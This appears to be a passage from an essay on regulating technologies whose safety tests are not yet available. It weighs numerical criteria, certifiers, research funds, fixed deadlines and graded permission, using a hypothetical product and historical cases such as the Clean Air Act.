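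A missed deadline is usually the least informative. The 1998 deadline for cosmetics was not based on a scientific estimate, so missing it showed little about toxicology and did not necessarily indicate bad faith.

A 50 percent chance of a higher standard halves a company's expected gain from funding research, whether the regulator is dishonest or has learned something important. This is awkward because a good regulator of a young science *should* expect to change its mind. It can reduce the damage by publishing the kinds of evidence that would lead it to reconsider the standard, and by letting a company that met the old standard keep a limited permission while it works on the new one. Limited permission is reasonable for a drug that might be slightly too weak, but would be reckless for a system that might cause a catastrophe.

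### Comparing the remedies

Numerical criteria mainly reduce companies' fear that the standard will be raised. If a clear number cut the chance of a raised standard from 50 percent to 10 percent, the faster search would be worth $150 million to Steward's maker instead of $83 million. But the number has to describe something researchers can measure repeatedly, as the limit on surviving bacteria did and the million-year dose limit at Yucca Mountain did not. A bad number can be worse than none, because companies will work towards it.

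Independent certifiers address the separate risk that the regulated party will lower the standard for itself. They cannot supply a missing method, and they may add requirements of their own, as the Orange Book's evaluators did. A certifier probably needs both independence from the company and a published standard that limits what it can demand.

**Outside research funds** help most when each company would rather let another pay for the research, or when all of them would prefer that no one fund it. Puller thinks a monopolist's reason to suppress innovation may justify public funding. The money could come from a charge on untested products that ends when the test becomes available. In the example, the charge must exceed (1 − *q*)*V*, or $50 million a year, to give Steward's maker a reason to want the test. That is half of Steward's income, so a small fee would raise money without changing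 what the maker wants. Whoever pays also needs some say over the spending, which the utilities that paid the American nuclear waste fee lacked.

**Fixed dates** change the incentive most directly. Suppose Steward can be sold for five years without a test, then must come off the market until it passes one, even if no test exists. The faster search would then be worth about $120 million to Steward's maker, instead of costing it $167 million as it did under the plain allowed-until rule.

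This works only if the maker believes the government will keep to the date. Let *z* be the chance that the government instead lets untested products stay on sale until a test exists. The maker's expected gain from the faster search is then proportional to *q* − *z*, so it will want the research only if Steward is more likely to pass than the government is to give way. A company that doubts its product and has already seen one postponement may rationally try to get another.

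Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, is less pessimistic. He noted that a government may prefer to relax an expensive standard at the deadline despite having threatened to enforce it, and that companies know this. Yet American carmakers did install pollution controls. He argues that they did so because the agency and the congressional committee behind a standard want it enforced for their own reasons, and companies cannot be sure the president can overrule them. Once a president grants relief, companies know that he can, and they stop preparing.

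In Kleit's model, if complying at the last minute would cost twice as much, a company that sees a 50 percent chance of relief still makes three-quarters of the ideal early investment. At a 90 percent chance, it makes a quarter. Companies in the model can always comply late by paying more, but that may be impossible when the science is missing.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 shows that a deadline can be flexible and still be useful. The law required drastic cuts in car emissions, but allowed the EPA to suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the technological assessments and hearings the agency held between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to grant a suspension. Requiring public evidence for an extension at least produces some knowledge. Still, the magazine *Resources* reported that standards under the 1970 law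 went unmet and deadlines moved back. Much the same happened with California's 1990 requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles, although Miller and Solomon credit it with rapid progress in electric vehicles and with helping to bring hybrids to market.

**Graded permission** rewards companies for partial progress. Suppose a simpler test would let Steward's maker sell to the 30 percent of towns that can most easily switch back to human operators. The maker would pay up to $50 million to speed up the test's development from the slow rate to the fast one, whereas under an all-or-nothing rule the test would be worthless to it. Regulators also get experience from a small number of towns before they decide about the rest.

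Under graded permission, however, a company that makes enough money at the 30 percent level may keep refining the simple test and never attempt the difficult one. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*, a review summarised by the National Academies, found some evidence that gradually rising standards lead to incremental innovation, while stricter and more disruptive ones promote more radical change. Grading suits a problem like Swiss voting, where each step used much of the same cryptography as the next. It is less promising if the early tests measure an AI model's capabilities and the last one has to measure its goals, because progress in measuring capabilities may not help with measuring goals.
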